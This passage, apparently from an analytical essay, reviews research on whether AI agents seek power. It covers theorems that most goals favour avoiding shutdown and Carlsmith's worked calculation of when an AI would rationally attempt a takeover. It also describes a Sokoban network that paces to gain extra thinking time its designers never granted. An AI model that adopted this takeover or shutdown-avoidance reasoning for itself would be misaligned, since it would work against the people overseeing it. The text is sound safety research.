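Suppose Bob's colleague Carol knows three plans that would bring her power and one that wouldn't, and each leads to a different outcome. She could rank the four outcomes in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the top outcome comes from a power-seeking plan. Bob knows one power-seeking plan and five others, and only 120 of his 720 possible rankings put the power-seeking plan's outcome first. The theorem now gives the opposite result for Bob, since five times as many variants of his goal favour a plan that wouldn't bring him power.

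If all these rankings are equally likely, Carol seeks power three times in four and Bob one time in six. Those averages stay the same if both become satisficers, choose noisily or take the better of two random plans. Judging plans poorly therefore doesn't make power-seeking less likely on average. Limited search can make it less likely only by changing which plans are in the set.

A single discovery can greatly change the set of plans an agent knows. Suppose Bob knows one power-seeking plan and five others, and is equally likely to choose any of them. He also knows ten different things he could do with a warehouse, but no way to get one. If he learns how to take over a warehouse, he gains ten more power-seeking plans, because each use leads to a different outcome. His chance of seeking power then rises from about 17% to about 69%. Learning ten ways to rob the same bank and buy the same boat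 would add little more than one plan, because they all lead to much the same outcome.

### Random actions and random destinations

The theorem even covers an agent that chooses among outcomes at random. In the video game Pac-Man, Turner's claim applies to a player who picks an ending at random and then steers towards it. Most of the ways the game can end lie beyond the first level, so this player usually has to survive that level. The claim doesn't cover a player who presses buttons at random, who soon runs into a ghost. Turner and Tadepalli compare the two players to someone driving to a random destination and someone turning the steering wheel at random.

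Suppose a maze has ten junctions, each with one safe exit and three fatal ones. Of the game's hundred possible endings, 99 lie beyond the maze. A player who moves at random gets through about once in a million attempts, while a player who picks an ending at random and knows how to reach it gets through 99% of the time.

So it matters where an agent is incompetent. If Bob forgets his plans halfway or drops them when he is tired, he resembles the player pressing buttons at random and won't hold on to power for long. If he barely cares which outcome he gets but is very good at carrying out whatever he picks, he tends to seek power as much as a fussier person with the same plans.

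### What training does to the argument

An AI system's options depend on what it discovered in training. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game that is hard for AI systems because the rewards are far apart. Suppose the designers can choose how much to reward the agent for each item it holds at the end. An early learning algorithm called DQN never gets out of the first room, so no choice of rewards can send it elsewhere. Another algorithm can explore three more rooms. If it stays in the first room because the key there is worth more than a sword in another room, swapping the two rewards sends it out to get the sword. Algorithms that explore the whole level are even more retargetable, meaning that changing the rewards can redirect them to more outcomes.

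Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better learning algorithms will generally be more retargetable, because people want algorithms that they can train for many tasks. In 2022 they thought the only reason trained agents did not resist shutdown was that the agents could not yet learn such complex sequences of actions. Their argument about the game is partly informal, but they have a proof for a much simpler learner, which tries five possible first moves, estimates their rewards and settles on the one that looks best. For any given move, at least four times as many variants of the reward lead the learner to settle on one of the other four moves as lead it to settle on that one.

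*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) addresses another gap, which is that developers train an agent towards something rather than picking its goal at random from all possible goals. But several goals can fit the same training. In the game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent on levels where a coin was always at the far end. When they later moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Both "get the coin" and "get to the end" had fitted its behaviour in training.

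Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns one of the goals that fit its training, with each equally likely, and acts on it perfectly. They then put it in a new situation where it can either shut down or go on to places it never saw in training. Since training never involved those places, swapping their rewards gives another goal that fits the training equally well.

If an agent's goal makes it shut down, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a place it can keep returning to makes it prefer to stay on. It would collect the reward only once by shutting down, but can collect it repeatedly in the other place. If there are n such places, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training lead the agent to avoid shutdown. That is at least half of them with one place and at least 90% with nine.

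The agent must also care enough about the future for the repeated visits to outweigh a single reward. If it reaches a place on the third step and stays there, the visits are worth γ²/(1 − γ) times the reward for one immediate visit, which is more than 1 when γ is above about 0.62. If it arrives on the tenth step, γ must be above about 0.82. An impatient agent therefore has fewer places that count towards n.

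The proof also requires that no place seen in training can be reached from the new situation, and that no reward is negative. The second requirement rules out an agent that finds being switched on unpleasant. The assumption that every goal that fits the training is equally likely seems the least realistic, since training might strongly favour some goals. The result also assumes that the agent pursues its goal perfectly, so it covers trained agents but not bounded ones.

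### From counting goals to predicting agents

Most objections to these arguments grant the agent perfect rationality, so they would still apply to more capable agents. Thorstad denies that agents will pursue power just because it is useful, and adds that even agents that pursue some power may not pursue so much that success would permanently disempower humanity. The fear of catastrophe depends on the much stronger claim that they will pursue that much. Hardly anyone tries to rule the world, partly because people expect to fail, but also because most don't find the prospect very appealing.

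He also doubts that counting variants of a goal reveals much about an agent. Suppose he can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two values would describe a robber, but he could not easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more variants in which he does something terrible, but it doesn't make him any more dangerous.

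In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith relays a similar point from the researcher Ben Garfinkel. Most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, but this is no reason to expect that a car won't work, because the people who assemble it don't arrange the parts at random.

Retargetability provides a partial reply. If developers can change what an agent does by changing its rewards, then an ordinary mistake could give it some of the swapped goals. But the theorem doesn't establish how likely such a mistake is. Krakovna and Kramar narrow the range of goals, but only for agents in situations completely unlike their training. Thorstad expects broad training to make such situations rarer and to leave less room for bad goals. Carlsmith thinks it is an open empirical question whether developers can control goals well enough.

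Thorstad also tries to show that the same counting argument can support the opposite conclusion. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a huge network of places that an agent can wander harmlessly forever but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem of Turner and colleagues implies that most goals favour going there, so developers could make agents safe just by telling them about it.

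The natural reply is that a sensible agent would see little difference between one sheep and the next, so Dreamland shouldn't count as many outcomes. Thorstad is sympathetic to this reply, but it makes the number of outcomes depend on what the agent cares about, which the counting was supposed to leave open. The same problem affects Bob's sixteen plans, which count as sixteen only if he could care about the differences between them.

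### More likely without being likely

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are random, but finds that this gives the usual argument for power-seeking less support than it needs. He notes that being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, but that he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the money less than the time it would take. Whether it is rational to pursue something depends on how useful it would be, what you would have to give up, the risks and the alternatives.

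Gallow imagines a superintelligent, perfectly rational agent called Sia and works out what she would probably do if her desires were random. He finds a bias towards actions that leave less to chance, preserve her current desires, or give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or gaining resources. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute the bias towards preserving desires, arguing that an agent can be rational about means without protecting its goals.

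A bias can also be too weak to matter. If someone asks Gallow to name a number between one and a billion, he is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but he is very unlikely to say either. A preference for more choices can also conflict with a wish to survive. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. The bias favours playing, because playing can lead to many more choices.

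A reader of an earlier draft of Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* objected that he was comparing whole plans when the question was about first steps. This difference matters in one of Gallow's examples, where Sia is offered a different prize each day and the game ends when she takes one. If there are 100 prizes and every plan is equally likely to be her favourite, she has a 99% chance of waiting on the first day, even though no single plan that involves waiting is more likely than the plan to take the first prize.

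The reader argued that improving one's technology is like waiting, since many good plans could begin with it. Gallow answered that such plans also tend to leave more to chance, which Sia is biased against. He didn't know which bias would be stronger. The reader then described a world in which technology makes each action more effective without adding options or uncertainty, so that neither bias applies.

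The reader seems right that convergence is about how plans begin. But how many plans begin with seizing power depends on the world and on what the agent can do in it, so we can't settle the question by considering random desires alone. For a bounded agent, how many begin that way also depends on which plans the agent knows.

### Options that power cannot rank

Tarsney proves that no ranking of situations by power can predict, for every pair of options, which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. Suppose Bob faces ten possible outcomes. He can either rule out one and leave the other nine equally likely, or make one three times as likely as each of the others.

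Whether Bob gains more useful power by ruling out an outcome or by making one more likely depends on how hard he is to please. If he is easy to please and dislikes only one outcome, ruling it out guarantees that he will be satisfied, while making a good outcome more likely gives him about a 92% chance. If he is hard to please and likes only one outcome, ruling out another gives him an 11% chance of getting the one he likes, while tripling its odds gives him a 25% chance.

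Some comparisons don't have this problem. If one option lets an agent do everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to take it. The extreme case is *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No option can be better than that for an agent that maximises expected value, although the losses or risks involved in getting it could still deter the agent.

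Tarsney's proof assumes an agent that makes no mistakes, so his objection would hold for an agent without limits. But it would have less force, because such an agent would be much more likely to have near-absolute power within reach. He also points out that an agent can have power without leaving anyone else worse off. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with whatever the others suggest, each of them has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't defer to each other.

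### When seizing power is the best option

Carlsmith asks when an AI would try to take over the world and be rational to do so. The AI would have to be able to make plans, act on them and stick to them. It would also have to care about outcomes far enough ahead for a takeover to be worthwhile, and consider a takeover as one of its options. Habits, short horizons and limited search can each prevent an AI from meeting one or more of these conditions.

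An agent that meets all these conditions would still have to prefer its best takeover plan to its best harmless plan. Whether it does depends on how much it likes the harmless plan, how much it would gain from a successful takeover, how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, how likely the takeover is to succeed, and how bad it would find failure.

Suppose an AI values its best harmless plan at 80, a failed takeover attempt at 0, and a successful one at 100, minus 5 for the lying and stealing involved. An attempt is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 80/95, or about 84%. If the AI valued the harmless plan at only 10, a chance of about 11% would be enough.

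Readers of Carlsmith's essay disagreed about which of these cases is more realistic. One expected an AI with alien values to see almost no value in any harmless plan. Another argued that even a selfish AI could sell its work and buy what it wanted, while a violent takeover would be costly and would turn both people and other AIs against it. A third replied that a takeover doesn't have to involve war, since AIs might persuade people to hand over control or find a legal way to do great harm.

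Carlsmith's objection depends more on the agent's limits than the other critics' objections do. He thinks the classic argument assumes that an AI could take over very easily and in many different ways. If that were true, the AI would have little reason to fear failure, and if it disliked lying or killing, it could look for a route that involved neither. Even a small advantage would then be enough reason to take over. In one well-known example, an AI seizes the world just to make sure it has made one paperclip. If the attempt carried even a 1% risk of getting the paperclip destroyed, leaving the world alone would look better to the AI.

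An AI without limits could still prefer a harmless plan. A takeover might spoil other things it wants, just as a person might rather spend the week with their family than begin a month-long campaign for power. Or it might be able to seize the world only by ruining it. Carlsmith concedes that a powerful enough AI might find a way to take over without these losses, but this assumes the AI has even more power. He thinks the balance of incentives is much less clear for weaker systems. He adds that their incentives matter a great deal because people may rely on these systems to help make later ones safe.

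## How more time and computing power change the balance

An agent that misses a plan today might find it with an extra hour to think or a faster computer. But thinking takes time that the agent could spend acting. If Bob compared every possible route home before leaving work, he would spend more time comparing than the best route could save him. So how much further an agent looks when it gains computing power depends on how it decides to stop thinking and how much computation each further step takes.

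### When to stop thinking

Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019), in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, propose a stopping rule for an agent that plans a few steps and then relies on cached values, a scheme they call *plan-until-habit*. If it has simulated three steps, it estimates the plan's value as

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³Q

where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards it foresees, γ is the discount factor and Q is the cached value of carrying on from there. The cached value may be wrong. By simulating a fourth step, the agent replaces part of this guess with a reward it can foresee, which makes the estimate more reliable.

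A better estimate helps only if it changes what the agent does. Let m be the estimated value of the best plan so far. For any other plan, the expected gain from simulating one more step is

E[max(μ′, m)] − m

where μ′ is the estimate that the other plan will have after the extra step, which the agent doesn't know yet.

Suppose the second-best plan trails the best by 1, and one more step of thought would shift its estimated value up or down by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. About 84% of the time, the plan would still be behind and the agent would have gained nothing. The other 16% of the time, the plan would move ahead by a little over 0.5 on average. The expected gain is therefore about 0.083.

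While the agent simulates another step, it forgoes the reward it could have earned in the meantime. Sezener and colleagues calculate this forgone reward as the agent's average reward per unit of time multiplied by the time the extra step takes. If the agent earns an average reward of 1 per second and needs a tenth of a second to simulate a step, it forgoes 0.1. That is more than 0.083, so the agent stops thinking and acts. On a computer ten times faster, it forgoes only 0.01, so it keeps thinking.

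Higher stakes also make more thinking worthwhile. If the second plan's estimated value is 10 below the first's, and more thought would shift that estimate by a standard deviation of 10, the expected gain is 0.83. This exceeds what the agent gives up by thinking longer in either case, so it keeps thinking. This is why Bob might spend a minute choosing lunch and a month choosing a house. Plans for gaining power often have high stakes, so an agent that followed this rule could give them a lot of thought once they had come to mind.

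The agent would give much less thought to a plan that looked clearly worse than the best one. The table uses the original standard deviation of 1, and the agent now loses 0.1 for each step of thought.

| How far the plan trails | Expected gain from one more step | How many times faster the agent must think to make it worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.0085 | 12 |
| 3 | 0.00038 | 260 |
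| 4 | 0.0000071 | 14,000 |

A plan that begins with a large loss could easily be in one of the lower rows. In simulations of the six-box game, Sezener and colleagues found that their agent pruned such plans less often when it had enough memory to simulate more steps. (Their model also implies more pruning at larger losses, whereas Huys and colleagues estimated about the same amount at all three sizes of loss.) More computing power should therefore weaken the protection that pruning gives, but an agent should need more of it to consider a plan that looks worse at first.

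Further thought about a plan is worth more when the agent is less certain of the plan's value. If a plan trails by 3 but further thought would shift its estimate by a standard deviation of 3, the expected gain is 0.25, more than 600 times the figure in the table. Uncertainty can therefore justify more thought about an unfamiliar plan than about a familiar one that looks equally bad. This makes novelty less reliable as a way to keep dangerous plans hidden, although the agent still has to think of the plan first.

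The rule counts only the gain from the next step of thought, so an agent could stop because it would learn little from one more step, even though five more would lead it to a much better plan. It could avoid this by working out the best series of steps to simulate, but that is very hard to compute.

The rule also has no effect on an agent that doesn't care about the future. If γ is 0, the agent gains nothing by looking ahead, however much time and computing power it has.

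### Why faster thinking may not be deeper

Suppose a faster computer also makes the agent more productive, so that it earns 10 per second instead of 1. A step of thought now takes a hundredth of a second, but the agent still gives up 0.1 in earnings because its time is worth more. If it earns more by making ten times as many decisions of the same size, it will look no further ahead than before. If it earns more because each decision is worth ten times as much, the expected gain from thinking further is 0.83, so it will keep thinking. A trading program that got faster might trade much as before, but it would have reason to look further ahead if its owners put it in charge of the whole bank.

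Experience can also make planning shallower. As an agent learns, its cached values become more reliable, so further thought changes its estimates less. In the example with a gap of 1, halving the standard deviation to 0.5 reduces the expected gain from 0.083 to about 0.004. The agent would then act at once even on the faster computer. Sezener and colleagues use this effect to explain why animals and people shift gradually from planning to habit as they practise a task.

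Cached values also guide the thinking an agent still does, much as they affect which dinners come to mind. In another of their simulations, an agent had to get from the middle of a 7-by-7 grid to one corner. With no experience, it searched about equally in all directions. After ten practice walks from each square, it searched mostly towards the corner.

A simpler rule would make extra computing power irrelevant. *A Novel Model for Arbitration Between Planning and Habitual Control Systems* (Sheikhnezhad Fard and Trappenberg, 2019) simulates a robot arm that reaches for targets. After the first two steps of each attempt, the arm acts from habit if its last reward prediction error was small, and otherwise plans. It came to rely on habit once it had learned where the rewards were. Like pure habit, this rule would never lead Bob to the new path while his usual walk went as expected. But a flood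 on his usual street would make him plan, so such an agent would be most likely to find new strategies after something had gone wrong.

All of this assumes that thinking delays acting, but an AI system with spare processors could do both at once. Bob could also think about the new path while he walked the old one. If an agent has nothing else useful to do with its time, it gives up nothing by thinking, and under the rule by Sezener and colleagues it would keep thinking as long as there was anything to gain. A system could therefore plan much further ahead on an idle night than on a busy day.

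### Planning under time pressure

People seem to plan further ahead when they have longer to choose. *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum* (Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues, 2016) tested this on 30 students using a longer version of the two-step task. Half had 2 seconds for each choice and the other half 0.7 seconds.

Players chose between two pictures, then between two more, and ended up in one of four places, only one of which held a prize. Each choice led to its usual destination 70% of the time. The prize stayed in one place for about five rounds and then moved.

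Players' choices after a win showed how far ahead they were planning. Suppose a player's first choice takes her to its usual destination, her second takes her to an unusual one, and she finds the prize there. If she plans both steps, she will start the next round with the other picture, because it is more likely to lead her back to the prize. If she plans only one step and then uses cached values, she will repeat her first choice, because it usually leads to the middle stage she just won from. If she acts purely from habit, she will repeat her first choice after any win, even if that choice took her to an unusual middle stage.

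Time pressure made students' planning shallower but didn't eliminate it. Students with more time showed stronger signs of planning both steps, whether or not they had just won. Students under more time pressure showed stronger signs of planning one step and then using cached values, but only after wins. In both groups, a mixture of these two kinds of planning, with no role for pure habit, best explained the first choice.

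The groups were small, and the comparison was only between planning one step ahead and planning two. As in the original two-step task, some players may also have misunderstood the rules. More recent results are mixed. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (Rafei, Suddell and colleagues, 2026) reports that devaluation tests and tests that change the correct response gave different results. An extra second does seem to help people plan a second step, but that is weak evidence about what an extra month would do for a plan of fifty steps.

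### Where chess players spend their time

Chess offers evidence from longer decisions. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* analyses more than 12 million online games. For each position, the researchers compared the chess program Stockfish's top move after a very shallow search with its top move after a much deeper one. They measured the value of thinking as the difference between the two moves in the player's chance of winning. In one position, capturing a pawn with the queen looked best at first but allowed the opponent to force checkmate, so the value of thinking was high.

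Under all 11 time limits in the data, players spent longer on positions where thinking was worth more. In games with ten minutes per player, they took about 6.7 seconds longer when thinking could raise their chance of winning by 40 percentage points than when it could not help. In one-minute games, the difference was about 0.67 seconds. Stronger players adjusted their time only modestly more than weaker players.

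Players can't know in advance what thinking will reveal, so the researchers also estimated how much an uncertain player should expect to gain from it, using a calculation similar to the one by Sezener and colleagues. This estimate predicted thinking time better. Players took longer when several moves looked close in value, even if their initial choice turned out to be the best.

The researchers don't claim that players do these calculations, and suggest that people might learn from experience in which situations thinking helps. If so, cached values partly control thinking too. An agent with plenty of computing power might then use it only on the kinds of problem where thinking had helped before. If it had never gained anything by thinking about how to take over a warehouse, it might not start doing so.

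The chess players' win rates also show that the loss from thinking longer rose faster than in proportion to the time spent and depended on how much time remained. A player with ten minutes left can easily spare five seconds, but a player with six seconds left can't. The simple formula, average reward multiplied by time, suits an agent that earns rewards at a steady rate. An agent with a deadline would have to think less as the deadline approached.

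### What a thousandfold increase buys

If an agent has b options at each step and compares every sequence, multiplying its computing power by k lets it look

ln k / ln b

steps further ahead. A thousandfold increase therefore adds about two steps with 30 options, as in chess, but about six with 3. If computing power doubled every year, the agent with 30 options would gain one step about every five years, and the agent with 3 would gain one about every 19 months.

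The agent with 3 options might be choosing among chunks. If each chunk contains ten actions, planning six more steps ahead means planning sixty more actions ahead. With the same added computing power, an agent that plans single actions can plan only two more actions ahead. Learning useful chunks can therefore help an agent plan much further ahead than a faster computer would.

Better cached values also reduce the number of steps an agent has to search ahead. If an agent with 30 options at each step learns to recognise a promising position two steps earlier, it gains as much as it would from a computer 900 times faster.

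Chess programs combine both kinds of saving. Many stop examining a move once they find a reply that makes it worse than another move. In the best case, this reduces the number of sequences to roughly its square root, as if each player had five or six options instead of thirty. A thousandfold increase in computation then adds about four moves instead of two. But the program gets close to the best case only if it examines the strongest moves first, which requires good quick estimates of which moves are strongest.

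An agent can use more computing power to search more often as well as more deeply. The earlier agent had a 1 in 625,000 chance of thinking through a long, unfamiliar plan on each attempt. If it made a thousand attempts a day instead of one, it would have a 44% chance of finding the plan within one year and a more than 99% chance within ten.

If a system thinks of each unfamiliar step only one time in ten, a plan with three more such steps is a thousand times harder to find, which cancels out a thousandfold increase in computing power. More computing power can therefore reveal plans that were only just out of reach while leaving slightly longer ones almost as hard to find as before. It also helps only if the attempts differ.

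### Game programs with and without search

Researchers can turn off a game program's search and see how well it plays on its cached values alone. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a program rated 1,658 when it plays the move its network suggests without searching. Its rating rises to 3,251 when it searches 100,000 times before each move, which takes less than five seconds on a gaming graphics card. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of the time, so this gap of nearly 1,600 points is very large. But going from 10,000 searches to 100,000 added only 137 points.

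The same project trained a much smaller network to imitate the large one. With 100,000 searches, the small network reached a rating of 2,873, about 240 points below the large network with 10,000 searches. The large network's better cached values therefore more than made up for running a tenth as many searches. Each search should take less time with a smaller network, which makes the comparison a little unfair, but in this case that may not close the gap.

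An older example comes from *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), which introduced AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions per second, because its network was much better at judging which positions were worth examining.

AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, shows that such judgement can come from search. During training, the program's search found better moves than its network suggested, and the network then learned to suggest those moves. Later searches started from these better suggestions and found even better moves. The finished program was more than 2,000 rating points stronger with search than without it, but the network alone was still a strong player because it had learned from millions of earlier searches.

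An experienced agent that plans less is therefore not always more short-sighted, because its actions can reflect all the planning it did before.

The Google DeepMind network that learned chess from Stockfish's evaluations is no longer the only one of its kind. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) reports that several networks, all trained by imitation, play at up to the strength of human masters with almost no search. Their ratings come from online games, where ratings run higher than in tournaments, and nobody has tested them at slow tournament speeds. Search still matters at the highest level. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes Stockfish 17, which searches, as the strongest chess program of its time.

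Search adds less in many other settings. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, a program that plans with a simplified model it learns instead of with the rules. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) tested how MuZero's planning helps. In most test environments, planning helped mainly during training, by providing better examples to learn from, and shallow planning often worked as well as deep planning. After training, search still helped much in only two environments, Go on a small board and Acrobot, in which the program has to swing a jointed pendulum upright.

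In situations MuZero had not trained on, search improved its performance only slightly, and only when its model was very accurate. This fits the earlier finding that an agent with a poor model does better with a short horizon. Extra computing power lets an agent explore its model more thoroughly, but it can't correct the model's errors. An agent that misunderstands how banks work would have to learn more about them, rather than just think for longer, to find a good way to rob one.

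The 2020 paper suggests that many popular test environments may be too easy to require sophisticated reasoning, so its experiments don't show that deep planning is useless in general. Taking power from people who resist is probably more like Go than like most of those environments.

### A network that paces before it acts

So far, people have decided how much their programs search. But a network can also learn to plan on its own, and even find a way to get more time to plan.

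The evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a type of network that learns Sokoban from reward alone, without a built-in model of the game. It runs the same layers several times before each move, and it plays Sokoban better than MuZero, which does have a built-in planner.

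In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside such a network. They trained simple classifiers to predict, from the network's activity for each square of the grid, which way it would later push a box off that square. These classifiers did far better than ones that saw only the puzzle. Together, the predictions tended to form connected paths from boxes to targets. In one puzzle, the network first planned an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. By altering the activity that represented a plan, the researchers could make the network follow a different plan.

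*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of how the network does this. The network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and it has learned how each push changes a box's position. Working from both ends can save a lot of computation. With 30 options at each step, an agent searching only from the start would have to compare 729 million six-step sequences. If it searched from both ends and could recognise where the paths met, it would have to compare only about 54,000 three-step sequences. Bob does something similar when he reasons that he needs money to buy a car and a job to get money.

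Extra computing time made a Sokoban-playing network less short-sighted, without any change to its rewards or training. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that they could predict the network's box pushes up to 50 steps ahead with more than 90% accuracy. When they froze the puzzle for six steps at the start while the network kept running, its success rate rose by 4.7%, with larger gains on puzzles that needed long solutions. On the puzzles that it solved only with this extra time, the network without it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early.

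This supports the view that some limits on an agent disappear when it has more time to think. The network had already learned what it needed to solve those puzzles, but it acted before its plan was ready.

In normal play, the puzzle doesn't freeze and each step carries a penalty of 0.1. Even so, the network sometimes walked in a circle back to where it started without touching a box. Most of these circles began within the first five steps. Its plans were worse than usual when it began a circle, and they improved about 60% faster than at comparable moments when it wasn't circling.

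Two more tests suggest that the pacing gave the network time to plan. When the researchers froze the puzzle for six steps at the start, about three-quarters of the early circles disappeared. When they replaced a circle with a pause of the same length, the network made the same moves for the next 30 steps in at least 60% of the puzzles. They think only a few of the circles were accidents.

Finishing a puzzle earned the network a reward of 10, so a step of pacing more than made up for its penalty if it raised the chance of finishing by more than one percentage point. Training reinforced pacing because it led to more reward, so the network didn't have to calculate this trade-off.

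The designers had fixed the amount of computation per move, but the network got more by pacing, which means making extra moves. An AI system's designers therefore may not fully control how long it thinks, even if they never meant to let it choose. Pacing is a small convergent strategy, since more time to think is useful for almost any goal. Trial and error can find it because it takes only a few steps, has little downside and helps within the same puzzle.

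The benefit of more time declined slightly, though, when the researchers froze the puzzle for more than 16 steps. They also adapted the network to larger grids and tested it on long zigzag corridors. It solved every corridor in grids of up to 15 by 15 squares but failed in larger ones, no matter how much time they gave it.

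## What longer thinking has done in people and in AI systems

When researchers gave the Sokoban network more time, it solved more puzzles, but its goal stayed the same. Extra thought might affect people and language models differently. If Bob leaves his neighbour's car alone only out of habit, a few minutes' reflection could lead him to take it. An agent that cooperates out of habit should then become more selfish the longer it thinks. Psychologists have tested a version of this prediction on tens of thousands of people, and researchers have begun to test related predictions on AI systems.

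### Cooperation as a habit

In 2012 David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak proposed what psychologists now call the *social heuristics hypothesis*. In daily life, people mostly deal with others who can return a favour or punish a cheat, so cooperating usually benefits them and becomes a habit. They bring the habit into situations where cheating would benefit them more, and drop it only if they stop to think.

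The hypothesis doesn't imply that thinking makes people selfish in every situation. Rand and Kraft-Todd (2014), in *Reflection does not undermine self-interested prosociality*, argue that reflection should not affect cooperation when cooperating is in a person's own interest. Someone whose daily life had rewarded selfishness would already have selfish habits.

To test the idea, researchers need a situation in which people clearly gain by being selfish. They often use a game in which four strangers get $4 each and decide how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally, so each dollar contributed returns 50 cents to every player, including the giver. If everyone gives all $4, each player ends up with $8. If one player keeps her $4 while the others give theirs, she ends up with $10 and they each end up with $6. The players are anonymous and play only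 once, so nobody can punish her.

Rand, Greene and Nowak told some students to decide within 10 seconds and others to wait at least 10 seconds. The hurried students gave 49.4% of their money on average, and the others gave 40.8%. The gap of 8.6 percentage points had a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 19, so the data were also compatible with no effect. But about half the hurried students had missed the deadline. Among the students who kept to the time limits, the gap was 15.3 points, and the paper relied on this comparison.

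Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the experiment in 21 laboratories with 3,596 people. Rand helped them plan it. This time the hurried participants gave 0.37 points less than the others, with a confidence interval from 2.6 points less to 1.9 points more. Among participants who kept to the time limits, the hurried ones gave 10.4 points more.

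The two results can differ so much because the participants who kept to the time limits in effect selected themselves. Only 34% of the hurried group answered in time, while 92.5% of the group told to wait did so. Suppose half of all people decide quickly and give 70%, and the other half decide slowly and give 40%, whatever the experimenter tells them. The hurried group and the waiting group then both give 55% on average. If the experimenter drops the slow deciders from the hurried group, its average rises to 70%, and time pressure seems to have added 15 points even though it changed no one's giving.

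*Cooperation, Response Time, and Social Value Orientation*, by Andrighetto, Capraro and colleagues, combined data on 5,232 people and found that slower choices were less cooperative among people who generally care about others, but more cooperative among individualists. Perhaps both groups decide quickly when the choice is easy for them.

In defense of the hypothesis, Evans and Rand (2018) reasonably object that experimenters can't force anyone to decide quickly. If most people ignore the deadline, comparing everyone may hide a real effect on the few who obey. In the replication, the deadline raised the share of people who answered within 10 seconds by about 27 percentage points. If it influenced only the people it sped up, the top of the confidence interval would correspond to an effect on them of about 7 points.

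But the deadline also affected people who missed it. In 20 of the 21 laboratories, the hurried group took roughly half as long as the other group on average. So the hurried group thought for less time but gave about the same amount. Experience doesn't explain the result either. Playing many such games might weaken the habit of cooperating in them, but among participants who had never played one, the hurried group gave 2.2 points less.

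### Results from many experiments

Rand's 2016 meta-analysis of 51 studies and 15,850 people found that people relying on intuition cooperated more when selfishness always paid best. For the experiments that used time pressure, however, Bouwmeester and colleagues report a difference of 1.3 points when the analysis included everyone and 4.3 points when it included only those who kept to the time limits.

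Researchers later pooled 82 experiments and found an average effect of about 2 points. Most of it came from six experiments that told people to follow their emotions rather than reason, in which the effect was about 15 points. Without those six, the effect was about 1 point and statistically indistinguishable from zero. People told to follow their emotions may take the instruction as a hint to be generous, so those six experiments may reveal little about habit.

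The evidence is similar for giving when nobody can give anything back. *Altruism, fast and slow?* combines 22 experiments with more than 12,000 people and finds that the average effect of intuition on giving is very close to zero. Intuition could still make some people give more and others give less.

Some results do favour the hypothesis. *Is intuition really cooperative?* reports that time pressure increased cooperation in an experiment designed to make more people meet the deadline. According to the paper, none of the 12 earlier tests by researchers independent of Rand's group had found this effect.

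Another possibility is that people's quickest reactions are selfish. *Rethinking spontaneous giving* (Capraro and Cococcioni, 2016) found that people under much more severe time pressure tended to be selfish, and suggests that cooperation appears only after a little thought. *The Dual-Process Approach to Human Sociality* (Capraro, 2024), a broader meta-analysis, concludes that intuition favours rules of thumb related to self-preservation. People avoid being harmed, avoid harming others (especially when it is risky) and dislike ending up with less than others. If Capraro is right, Bob doesn't need to reflect before he starts looking after himself.

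A few extra seconds of thought don't reliably make people greedier. Any average effect is probably a point or two.

### What a four-dollar game can show

A selfish player in this game gains at most $2 and can't use it to control anyone. The game has only one round, so she can't buy influence over a later one. The game therefore tests whether people will take a small, safe profit at the expense of strangers, which is very different from trying to take over a company.

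The game also leaves participants nothing to discover. The instructions in the replication told them that they would lose money by contributing. The game therefore tests fairly directly what people choose once they know the selfish option, but it doesn't test whether longer thought would help them find a route to power. In the experiments on immoral acts, by contrast, people with a little more time were more willing to accept that a theft was possible. But realizing that he could take the car would not necessarily lead Bob to take it.

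People can also cooperate in order to gain power. An ambitious politician may be generous for years because she needs allies, and thinking harder about her career might make her more generous. A one-off anonymous game can't measure this effect, because it removes every reason to be generous except kindness and habit.

### Why language models are a different case

A language model, unlike a brain-like agent, first learns to predict human writing, and its developers then train it further with examples and rewards. When it "thinks longer", it writes more text before it answers. That text can be planning, as when the model lists several options and works out where each leads, but it can also be more of what people tend to write on the subject. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a language model isn't an optimiser before reinforcement learning, and that developers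 have to train it to act like one.

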